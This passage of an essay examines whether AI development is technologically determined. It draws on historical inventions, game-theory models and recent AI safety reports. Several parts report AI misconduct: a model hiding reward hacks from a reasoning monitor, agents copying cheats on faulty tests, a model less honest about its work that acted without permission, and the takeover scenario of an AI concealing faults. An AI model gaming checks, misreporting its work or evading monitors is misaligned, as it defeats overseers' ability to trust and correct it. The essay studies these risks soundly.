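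These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. Suppose that five people are working on a problem independently and each has a 40 per cent chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. If one gives up, the chance is still 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. Similarly, an engineer who resigns from an AI company on principle does little to reduce the chance that the technology will be built.

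The calculation assumes, though, that nothing stops all five at once. Hall and Héroult worked independently, but both relied on the electric generators, chemistry and buyers for a light metal that the industrial world provided. If a government had banned the work, or if electricity had stayed too expensive, both would have failed for the same reason. Simultaneous invention is therefore strong evidence that the course of technology doesn't depend on any one inventor, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on what whole societies do. The sample is also biased, since nobody can list the possible inventions that no one pursued.

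Societies without contact would be a better test, because they don't share institutions or investors. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, cotton clothing, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They also list the concept of zero, a poor example because Europeans learned it from India by way of Arabic mathematicians.

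Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built paved causeways, one over sixty miles long, but nobody there used carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago doubts it because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts themselves. The Romans made a very durable concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two millennia, and large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state. A determinist can say that all of these things eventually became widespread. Drago calls that claim unfalsifiable, and it is hard to refute because it sets no deadline.

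Isolated societies do seem to converge at a coarse level, with several developing major technologies such as farming and writing independently. But writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia, and a pattern that allows delays that long is little help in predicting whether AI will arrive this decade or this century. The Aztecs did not develop wheeled transport, which came to Mexico with the Spanish conquest. This suggests that contact between rivals spreads technology more reliably than independent discovery does.

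### Technologies that people held back

Even if people can't refuse a technology, they seem to have come close to doing so several times. Barnett and colleagues themselves discuss nuclear power, which nearly ended in the United States, and human cloning, which no country has allowed to become a practice. They argue that the United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams also heat homes. They accept cloning as a genuine counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

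They think nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison for AI. No conventional weapon comes close to them, and many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also cite other failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given the government a back door into private messages. That policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

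Encryption is probably the best example for people who argue that such AI is inevitable, but it's a poor model for the most advanced AI. An encryption program is small, and anyone with a computer can copy and run it. Training a leading AI model takes very many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can detect and measure. The comparison fits better after training, because a finished model is a file that people can also copy.

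The record on nuclear weapons is more mixed than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Nine states have them, but many others, including Germany and Japan, have had the industry to build them for decades and have not done so. Barnett and colleagues could answer that American protection substitutes for having a bomb. That's plausible, but it means that diplomats can create a substitute, so the third premise leaves much more room for choice than it seemed to. Building the bomb also did not determine what people would do with it, as no state has used one in war since 1945.

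Drago makes a similar point about energy. For a long time, fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors then funded wind and solar power before these could compete, and growing production brought the costs down. On this view, the lack of a substitute is a reason to start developing one. Drago calls this approach differential technological development, a term for speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

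Barnett and colleagues argue that there is no substitute for AI that replaces people. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, for example, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Tools always require a human, who limits how much work gets done. Drago instead proposes combining AI that assists people, very capable systems for narrow fields, and personal models that act for their owners. These would have more individual customers than full automation has, so their makers would learn faster from use.

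Both sides have a commercial interest in this question. Mechanize ended its essay with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing personal models. The evidence since they wrote favors Mechanize's position. Drago relied partly on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, but by 2026 companies were competing to sell agents that finish hard tasks without help. Assistive AI may well keep a large market, but to prevent autonomous AI, it would have to be so good that nobody anywhere found it worthwhile to build a system that works alone.

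The third premise also has a logical weakness, because nobody has said how to measure a decisive advantage in advance. Drago complains that if people abandon a technology, a determinist can always conclude that it wasn't decisive. For example, most states agreed to give up biological weapons in the 1970s, perhaps out of restraint, or perhaps because generals thought they were of little use. But the Soviet Union thought them useful enough to run a huge secret programme in breach of the treaty.

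Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued for restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). Grace pointed out that people slow valuable technologies all the time, often without a world government or a dramatic ban. Examples include medical research, nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. Slowing AI could likewise involve modest steps, such as companies testing for longer or researchers choosing other projects.

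Grace's examples are enough to refute the idea that people never pass up a profitable technology. In most of them, however, refusal lost a country money or harmed its people's health but didn't leave it vulnerable to an enemy. A government that bans modified maize can change its mind in twenty years. The harder cases are those in which a rival may act before the government can reverse its decision.

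### How competition could fix the course

Barnett and colleagues assert that a nation refusing advanced AI would quickly fall far behind. The theory behind such claims is what Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism, a mechanism of competition. He presents it as a special case of a general theory of selection, in which different ways of organising technology and society compete to survive.

Selection needs three conditions. Societies must differ in which technologies they adopt. The differences must affect their wealth or power, in a world where weak societies suffer. And successful arrangements must last and spread, whether by growth, conquest or imitation. If all three are met, free choices at a small scale can add up to a nearly fixed result at a large scale.

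A small model shows how. Suppose that societies producing 1 per cent of the world's output adopt a new technology and everyone else refuses it for ever. If the adopters grow at 5 per cent a year and the refusers at 2 per cent, the ratio of their outputs changes by a factor of 1.05/1.02 each year. The adopters overtake the refusers when

(1.05/1.02)^t = 99,

which takes about 160 years. No society has changed its mind, and each was free to choose, yet the technology ends up dominant. If the technology let its adopters grow at 30 per cent a year, as some people hope advanced AI will, the same process would take about 19 years. In practice it would be quicker still, because leaders who saw it coming would imitate the winners.

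The model helps explain the difference of scale that Misa noticed, since refusals that look decisive inside one ministry or company may hardly affect the outcome among all states over two centuries. Unlike a law of history, the mechanism has limits. It should work best for technologies that matter to armies and economies, and be weak where rivals are far away. Tokugawa Japan, for example, restricted firearms and foreign trade for more than two hundred years, until American warships arrived in the 1850s.

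Research in political science gives some support to the claim that AI able to replace people will inevitably be built. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion by countries that have it. But they study adoption, and most states adopt technology that somebody else invented. Their argument therefore gives more direct support to the claim that AI would spread quickly once it existed than to the claim that somebody must create it.

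Competition can also lead everyone to a result that nobody wants. Imagine two rival states deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system. A state that builds alone gains an advantage a, and the one left behind suffers a loss d. If both build, neither gains an advantage. Each system that anyone builds also exposes both states to a danger that costs each of them r. The payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
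|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −d − r |
| Build | a − r | −2r |

If r is smaller than both a and d, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a = 10, d = 10 and r = 4, both build and both get −8, although both would have got 0 if neither had built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is how people acting freely and reasonably could cause a catastrophe that no law of history made inevitable.

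Grace argued that racing makes no sense for anyone who expects the winner to die with everyone else. In the model, the pattern breaks if r is 15, because holding back is then better whatever the rival does. But the two sides may disagree about r, and the less worried one will build. Evidence that convinces both governments of the danger could therefore change the outcome, even if neither becomes kinder.

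A binding agreement instead changes the payoffs. Suppose the two states agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and penalise a caught cheat by f. Cheating then yields a − r − qf, so the agreement holds if qf is greater than a − r. With the original numbers and an even chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 12. Promises alone are not enough, as the Soviet weapons programme showed, so how easily inspectors can count chips becomes a serious political question.

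Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The agreement, as reported, included no penalties. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. His reasoning is a little odd from Dafoe's point of view, since a country with a large lead can slow down with the least risk of being overtaken.

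Selection has another limit that matters particularly for catastrophic risk. It weeds out harmful technologies by weakening the societies that adopt them, which works only if other societies survive to replace them. If an AI system harmed every country at once, refusing it would have protected nobody, and no country that had been more cautious would be left to take over. Competition can explain why people might build such a system, but it doesn't show that the technologies that win out will benefit the societies that adopt them.

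### When, in what order and with what safeguards

The claim that AI able to replace people will be built usually means that it will be built eventually, which leaves open most of what determines the risk. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of the claim. It states that *if* scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, then people will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom allows that funding can affect which capabilities come first, but he holds that the neglected ones still arrive, because general progress eventually makes them so easy to develop that a small effort is enough.

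The claim of inevitability depends on research continuing. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed, and research might have stopped for a very long time. Critics of the Mechanize essay use Petrov to argue that one person's decision can change history. They are right, but the kind of decision matters. Petrov may have preserved the conditions for technological progress. Nobody has an example of one person's decision permanently removing a useful capability from a world that kept doing research.

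A ban on AI alone would not be the general halt to research that Bostrom's conjecture makes an exception for, because other research would continue. If the ban lasted forever and nobody got round it, the conjecture would be false. Bostrom was right to call it a conjecture, because nobody can observe the end of technological history. Even if it is true, it does not settle when technologies will be developed, in what order, or with what safeguards.

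Suppose that AI able to replace people is certain to arrive, and that it would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived today. Suppose also that safety research halves this chance every ten years. If people build it after t years, the risk is

0.5 × 2^(−t/10).

The risk is about 35 per cent if they build it in five years and about 18 per cent if they wait fifteen. The technology is certain to be built in both cases, but the ten-year delay roughly halves the risk.

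The halving is an assumption, and delay might not help that much. Some safety research requires studying advanced models, so a pause that also stopped their development could leave researchers with little to learn from. Chips might accumulate during a pause and make progress more sudden when it ended. If a careful developer stopped alone, a careless one might take the lead. These are good arguments about which delays are worth having, but anyone who makes them accepts that timing can change the risk.

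Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also urge their readers to hasten full automation, which makes sense only if its date depends on what people do. They are therefore determinists only about whether full automation will happen, and the choice they leave, between hurrying and waiting for others, is still a large one.

In 2026 OpenAI delayed a model but did not abandon it. In early August the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, so it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). About four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026)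 reports.

The next delay, in late September, went further. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon notes that this was its second such halt in three months. Days later the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did so because the model, though better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help, was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. The model also continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the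 bar".

Beaumont described this as a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model at all. Both descriptions are fair, because the company gave up one model but told Zeff that it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (November 2026).

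OpenAI's decision shows that a company under heavy competitive pressure can refuse to sell a finished product because of how it behaves. A determinist can point out that the refusal caused a delay of only a few weeks, which is roughly what Dafoe's mechanism would predict for one company with strong competitors. But OpenAI was not trying to give up on capable AI, so the case can't show that giving it up is impossible. Whether the refusal reduced the risk depends on how much safer the replacement was, which can't be determined from its release date.

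### Inevitable and welcome, or inevitable and alarming

The Mechanize essay presents full automation as both inevitable and good. It predicts medical cures, longer lives and material abundance, but argues for these benefits only in a short closing passage. Its determinism doesn't support this optimism, because an inevitable outcome can be good or catastrophic.

Keller's *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to the essay, starts from much the same determinism but reaches a far less cheerful conclusion. Keller thinks that how a society produces its wealth largely explains how it treats people. Rice needs shared irrigation, while wheat suits family farms. Farming with heavy ploughs rewards physical strength and tends to make societies more patriarchal than farming with hoes. States that live off oil or minerals often treat their citizens badly because they don't depend on their citizens' work.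 If AI did all the valuable work, governments everywhere might be in that position, and people would have to rely on their rulers' kindness.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize has shared some of this worry. Drago, who also accuses Mechanize of using inevitability as an excuse, quotes an article Barnett wrote earlier in 2025 about AI able to do every human job. Barnett guessed that there was about a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People with low wages could still avoid poverty by living on investments or public payments, which is what Mechanize expects. But Barnett also wrote that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case such AI could well leave them worse off.

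Keller doesn't conclude that people should simply stop developing AI. Delay also does harm, such as the deaths that self-driving cars would have prevented, and Keller would not want the United States to halt its AI progress alone. Keller offers a comparison with the end of the British Empire, which was too expensive to last forever. America left early by fighting a war, Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, and in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. Someone who had correctly predicted in 1770 that all four would become independent would still have had good reason to care how it happened.

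## Are unintended consequences a form of determinism, and are they enough for catastrophe?

Rival states can knowingly build a dangerous technology because each fears being left behind. The unintended-consequence account is about dangers that people don't foresee. It assumes less than the other forms of determinism, since it requires no law of history or society that puts efficiency above everything, only people who can't predict what their inventions will lead to. Hardly anyone doubts that people are ignorant in this way, but there is dispute about whether their ignorance amounts to determinism. This matters for AI because many warnings of catastrophe describe something that nobody intended.

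### Bimber against Dafoe

Bimber excludes this account from technological determinism because unforeseen effects still depend on choices and because they are not peculiar to technology. For example, the United States' ban on alcohol in 1920 enriched gangsters, which few of its supporters intended. If every unintended consequence counted as technological determinism, the term would cover many events like this that have nothing to do with technology.

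In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) emphasizes that actions have always had unexpected consequences. Solon of Athens warned in a poem that all action is dangerous because nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. Machiavelli compared fortune to a river in flood, and Hannah Arendt thought that the meaning of a deed becomes clear only when the chain reaction it started is over. But Winner thinks that modern technology makes the problem worse, because people develop many technologies at once, each for narrow purposes, and these interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. He calls the result "technological drift" and suggests that this may be a better label than determinism.

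Drift also undermines a standard account of democracy, in which people notice when something threatens their interests, organise, and compete with other groups. If a technology changes their lives quickly, they may learn that they had an interest at stake only after they have lost. By then they can ask for compensation but not for a different outcome. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", after the farmer who shuts the barn door when the horses have gone.

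Dafoe draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that if the effects of technology are powerful enough and unforeseeable enough, the mild premise that technology shapes society turns into hard determinism in practice. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Technology affects how people live.
2. Some of its effects are too powerful for people to resist easily.
3. The people who adopt a technology often can't foresee those effects.
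4. People can steer only towards or away from outcomes that they foresee.
5. Technology therefore changes society in major ways that nobody steers, which in practice is hard determinism.

The weak point is the last step. Suppose that a society must adopt one of two technologies, that one of them will ruin it, and that nothing distinguishes them in advance. Its choice decides whether it is ruined, but it can do no better than toss a coin. If somebody then invents a test that identifies the ruinous technology 90 per cent of the time, the risk falls from 50 per cent to 10. If hard determinism were true, either technology would ruin the society, and even a perfect test would be useless.

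So Bimber is right that the outcome depends on choice, and Dafoe is right that people without a test can't use their choice to get what they want. The difference doesn't matter in practice to those people, but it matters a lot to anybody who might fund a test. Much AI safety research is an attempt to build one.

### Unforeseen and uncontrollable

Dafoe's argument also treats the moment of adoption as the only chance to control a technology. People can often correct a technology after they have seen what it does. An unforeseen outcome is uncontrolled at first, but it is uncontrollable only if correction also fails. Dafoe discusses two cases that help show when correction fails.

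One example is the machine gun combined with barbed wire. American farmers bought barbed wire in the 1870s to fence in cattle, and Hiram Maxim built his machine gun in the 1880s. Together with artillery, they killed so many soldiers in frontal attacks that the Western Front hardly moved between late 1914 and early 1918. Most generals had expected a short war of movement, but the outcome was foreseeable. The Polish banker Jan Bloch had predicted in 1898 that soldiers with modern rifles and guns would dig in and that a great war would become a long stalemate.

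Even if the generals had all believed Bloch, they would still have wanted machine guns, since an army without them would have been slaughtered by an army with them. Foresight might have persuaded governments to avoid the war, but it would have done little to free an army already fighting from needing the guns. The case therefore supports Dafoe's other mechanism, military competition, better than it supports the idea that ignorance makes technology uncontrollable.

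The snowmobile is a better example. Winner takes it from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile in the 1960s for fishing trips, and the herders soon saw that it could replace skis and dogsleds. It let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter with their animals. The tame reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the machines stampeded pregnant females. Families needed cash to buy and run the machines, and many had to sell their animals and give up herding, so a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

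The Skolts chose the snowmobile, and it did what they had bought it for. They noticed the harm fairly soon, but by then one family could not go back to skis, which were little use for rounding up animals that had gone wild. An agreement among all the herders to limit the machines might have worked in the first winters, but nobody had much reason to propose one then because the machines looked like a plain improvement. Pelto concluded that neither technological nor cultural causes alone explained the changes, partly because individuals adapted so differently.

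How much such a case supports determinism depends on why nobody foresaw the effects. In a 1936 article, Robert Merton listed five reasons. People may lack facts they need. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other effects. Their basic values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change what people do and turn out false as a result. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged them to organise and so helped to prevent that misery.

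Dafoe's argument needs unintended consequences that come from ignorance no affordable research could have cured. Checking could have caught an error, and better incentives might slow down people who ignore side effects because they are in a hurry. Winner says that many of the ills people call unintended, such as the rising noise of cities, "could very well have been foreseen and avoided". He calls unintended consequences "not *not* intended", meaning that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them.

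Merton's last reason creates a difficulty for anyone who warns about AI. If a warning leads to precautions and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning will look like a false alarm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people learn what needs controlling only when a technology is already hard to change. It is easier to test with three quantities. Let d be the time from adoption until people recognise the harm, r the time they then need to agree on a response and carry it out, and e the time until the technology is so entrenched that they are no longer willing to pay for the change. Correction succeeds if

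d + r < e.

The dilemma is that d alone is often longer than e. Among the Skolts, d was perhaps a few winters, but e was even shorter.

CFC refrigerants had a much longer delay and a better outcome. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable, and hardly anyone then could have guessed that they would damage the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the damage in 1974, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987, so d was about 44 years and r another 13. By then CFCs were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world, but governments still phased them out almost completely. It helped that a few large companies made most of them and that chemists could find substitutes.

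The example refutes any general claim that people can't control what they failed to foresee. It also shows that e depends on how many firms make a technology, what could replace it and how much a government will spend, so e isn't a fixed property of the technology. Collingridge treated the dilemma as a reason to plan for mistakes. He recommended choosing technologies whose errors show up quickly and are cheap to correct, which shortens d and lengthens e.

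### Unintended effects and unintended habits

"Unintended" can mean two things when applied to AI. A system may work as designed and still change society in ways that nobody wanted, as the snowmobile did. Or it may fail to work as designed because training gave it an aim or habit that its makers never intended.

A news recommender illustrates the difference. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a set of articles with made-up readership figures, in which the popular articles were mostly false. A perfect ranking by views would have filled 72 per cent of the top fifty places with misinformation. A program that produced this ranking would be doing what somebody asked for, with no hidden defect, so the remedy would be to ask for something else.

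Unintended habits come from the way developers train models. Developers score a model's attempts at a task instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model can score well by cheating, training may strengthen the cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Unlike with the snowmobile, developers can look for bad habits in a laboratory before release. This could make d very short, but d will not be short if the model also learns not to show the habit.

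Google had a small accident of this kind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

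If those features are a fair measure of hacking, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small, and Google did not use it in any released model.

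The general effect was already known from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid (2026) recounts in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Under strong training pressure to satisfy a monitor of their reasoning, models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. In Merton's terms, Google's accident was an error rather than ignorance, because the company's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and the penalty was applied there anyway. That is a worrying but ordinary engineering problem, of a kind that better checks can catch, as they did here.

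### When agents learn from one another

Vaid's own experiments are about habits that spread between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could therefore pass that test only by cheating. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

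When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which nobody would have written to encourage cheating. It told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in a comparable team cheated without it.

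When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record influences agents partly by implying that cheating is allowed and partly by showing them code that passes.

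A warning from an honest agent in the team chat greatly reduced cheating when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated without the "accepted" label and 82 per cent cheated with it. This looks like a small-scale version of Collingridge's dilemma, although Vaid varied the label in this experiment, not when the warning arrived. Adding one line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance partly reversed the label's effect, reducing copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

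Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept it at 12 per cent. The habit did not last, as all 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem followed the rule. Not all models have the habit either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show that cheating can spread easily among agents, but not how often it starts in the companies that use them.

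Srinivasan and colleagues looked at a different failure, in which the agents don't copy anything bad but nobody takes charge. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, each with one part of the program. The instructions said that a missed case was fatal and set two goals: to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 people would already bring the average to

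(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to give up something, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, which means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for the two weaker models. The problem did not consistently grow with capability, since on the news recommender Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

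Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams less often tested the whole program, noticed harm, or tried to fix harm they had noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested, noticed and tried to fix. Another AI model coded these behaviours from the transcripts with access to the outcome of each run, so hindsight may have biased its judgements. It had to quote evidence for each one, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. On the recommender, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

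It's hard to call the teams' failure technologically determined, because a better division of labour largely fixed it. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This combination brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task with every model, and close to it on the recommender with all but one. Letting the agents talk in a group chat, having them review one another's work, or telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

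Winner quotes a complaint in an American report that no institution had the job of putting "the strongest possible case against a particular trend". The report proposed giving somebody that job, and Winner mocked such proposals as patches on a machine that was running out of control. A safety lead is a patch of this kind, so the remedy would not have surprised him, though its success might have. However, nine agents with one shared folder are much easier to patch than a country.

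### From unintended to catastrophic

None of this is enough to argue for catastrophe. Unintended consequences need not be harmful. Winner points out that technology has unexpected benefits too, and that people talk about unintended consequences mostly when they dislike them. An argument for catastrophe needs a reason to expect harm, and must also show that the harm would be very large, happen faster than people could correct it, and be irreversible.

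The scale of an unintended failure depends partly on the technology itself, because software is easy to copy. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each buy a triage program, and that any program has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fatal defect. On average, 10 hospitals will have a defective one. If separate teams wrote all 1,000 programs, the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If every hospital runs a copy of the same program, the average is still 10, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail together. Easy copying makes this possible, but whether hospitals all buy the same program depends on markets, purchasing rules and regulators.

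Speed is a claim about technology and institutions together, because it compares how fast the harm grows with how fast people respond. If harm affects n₀ people at first and doubles every D months, it reaches N people after

T = D × log₂(N/n₀) months.

A harm that spreads from a thousand people to a billion doubles about 20 times. If it doubles every year, people have 20 years to deal with it, and a government that needs five years to act will do so when the harm has reached about 32,000 people. If it doubles every month, they have 20 months, and the same government will act far too late. In Vaid's networks, the share of cheats doubled about every two rounds, and a round lasts only as long as an agent spends on a programming problem. A committee can't respond that quickly, though an automatic check might. Slow harm can also go uncorrected if the people who could act never agree to do so,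 in which case the failure is almost entirely institutional.

Irreversibility can also be either technical or social. No law can bring back the dead or recall a model that strangers have downloaded. But a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. If it won't because its customers have come to depend on the model, the obstacle is social, as it was for Skolt families who had sold their reindeer. A misaligned system that resisted being switched off would make the obstacle technical again, which is why the argument that AI could take over relies so heavily on that possibility.

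In his account of drift, Winner says that there are almost no means of controlling the combined effects of new technologies "except in cases of extreme danger or disaster". The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that control is possible in such cases, though in this case it came after 346 people had died. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, both after software that most of the pilots' training had not mentioned pushed the nose down. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the airlines' remaining 737 MAXs stayed on the ground until Boeing had changed the software.

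Regulators could learn from those crashes because each one destroyed a single aircraft. A failure that was global, fast and permanent would allow no second attempt, so people would have to foresee it or learn from smaller, earlier failures. The experiments with cheating and careless agents produced small failures of this sort in laboratories, where they hurt nobody. Anyone who argues that unintended consequences will end in catastrophe has to explain why such warnings would not come in time, or why people would not act on them.

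## Which form does the argument for an AI takeover need?

According to the takeover argument, people might not get a second chance, because a misaligned AI more capable than they are would have a reason to hide its faults until nobody could stop it, and then to keep anyone from correcting it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this picture of technology is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself helps determine what it becomes.

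The charge is that people who fear a takeover treat the arrival of dangerous AI as something nobody can prevent, and that they credit a tool with aims of its own. These are separate complaints, since a person can do either without the other, and only the first is plainly about determinism.

### A test for determinism

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for determinism in one manifesto from each of three rival camps in the AI debate. For people who fear extinction, they chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for about two decades. For people who want to develop AI as fast as possible, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen. For critics of the harm that AI already does, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research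 Institute (DAIR). They asked four sets of questions about each text, including a set on whether it depicts AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape.

They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic" because MIRI describes an arms race heading for a threshold beyond which people permanently lose control, treats disaster as virtually certain unless governments act drastically, and offers only one remedy, a global "off switch" for AI development. They admit that MIRI sees a narrow window for action, but think that a stark choice between a halt and extinction follows a deterministic logic.

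But a choice between two options is still a choice. A doctor who says that a patient will probably die without an operation would be a fatalist only if they added that the operation would make no difference. MIRI says that its off switch would make a difference. Oldenburg and Papyshev do show that MIRI leaves people very few options, which is a feature of soft determinism, and a reader can fairly ask whether there are so few.

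Their test also finds determinism in the other two texts. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but they count him as a determinist because he treats free markets as the only route to prosperity. DAIR openly challenges determinism, but they count it too, because it expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. They conclude that the three camps share a hidden assumption. A simpler explanation is that the test finds determinism in any claim that harm will follow unless people act, which would include almost anyone who predicts harm and recommends a remedy. The study can't rule this out because it covers only three texts and the test found determinism in all of them.

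### An argument that begins with "if"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, give the best-known version of the takeover argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "It" is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write a modern AI's aims into it, so its aims are a by-product of training.
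2. These aims match the intended ones only loosely. Evolution shaped people to seek food that is rich in energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.
3. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to interfere.
4. A superintelligence in conflict with people would win, even though nobody can say how. A beginner who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict the result.
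5. Developers can't learn from a failure that kills everyone, so their method has to work the first time.

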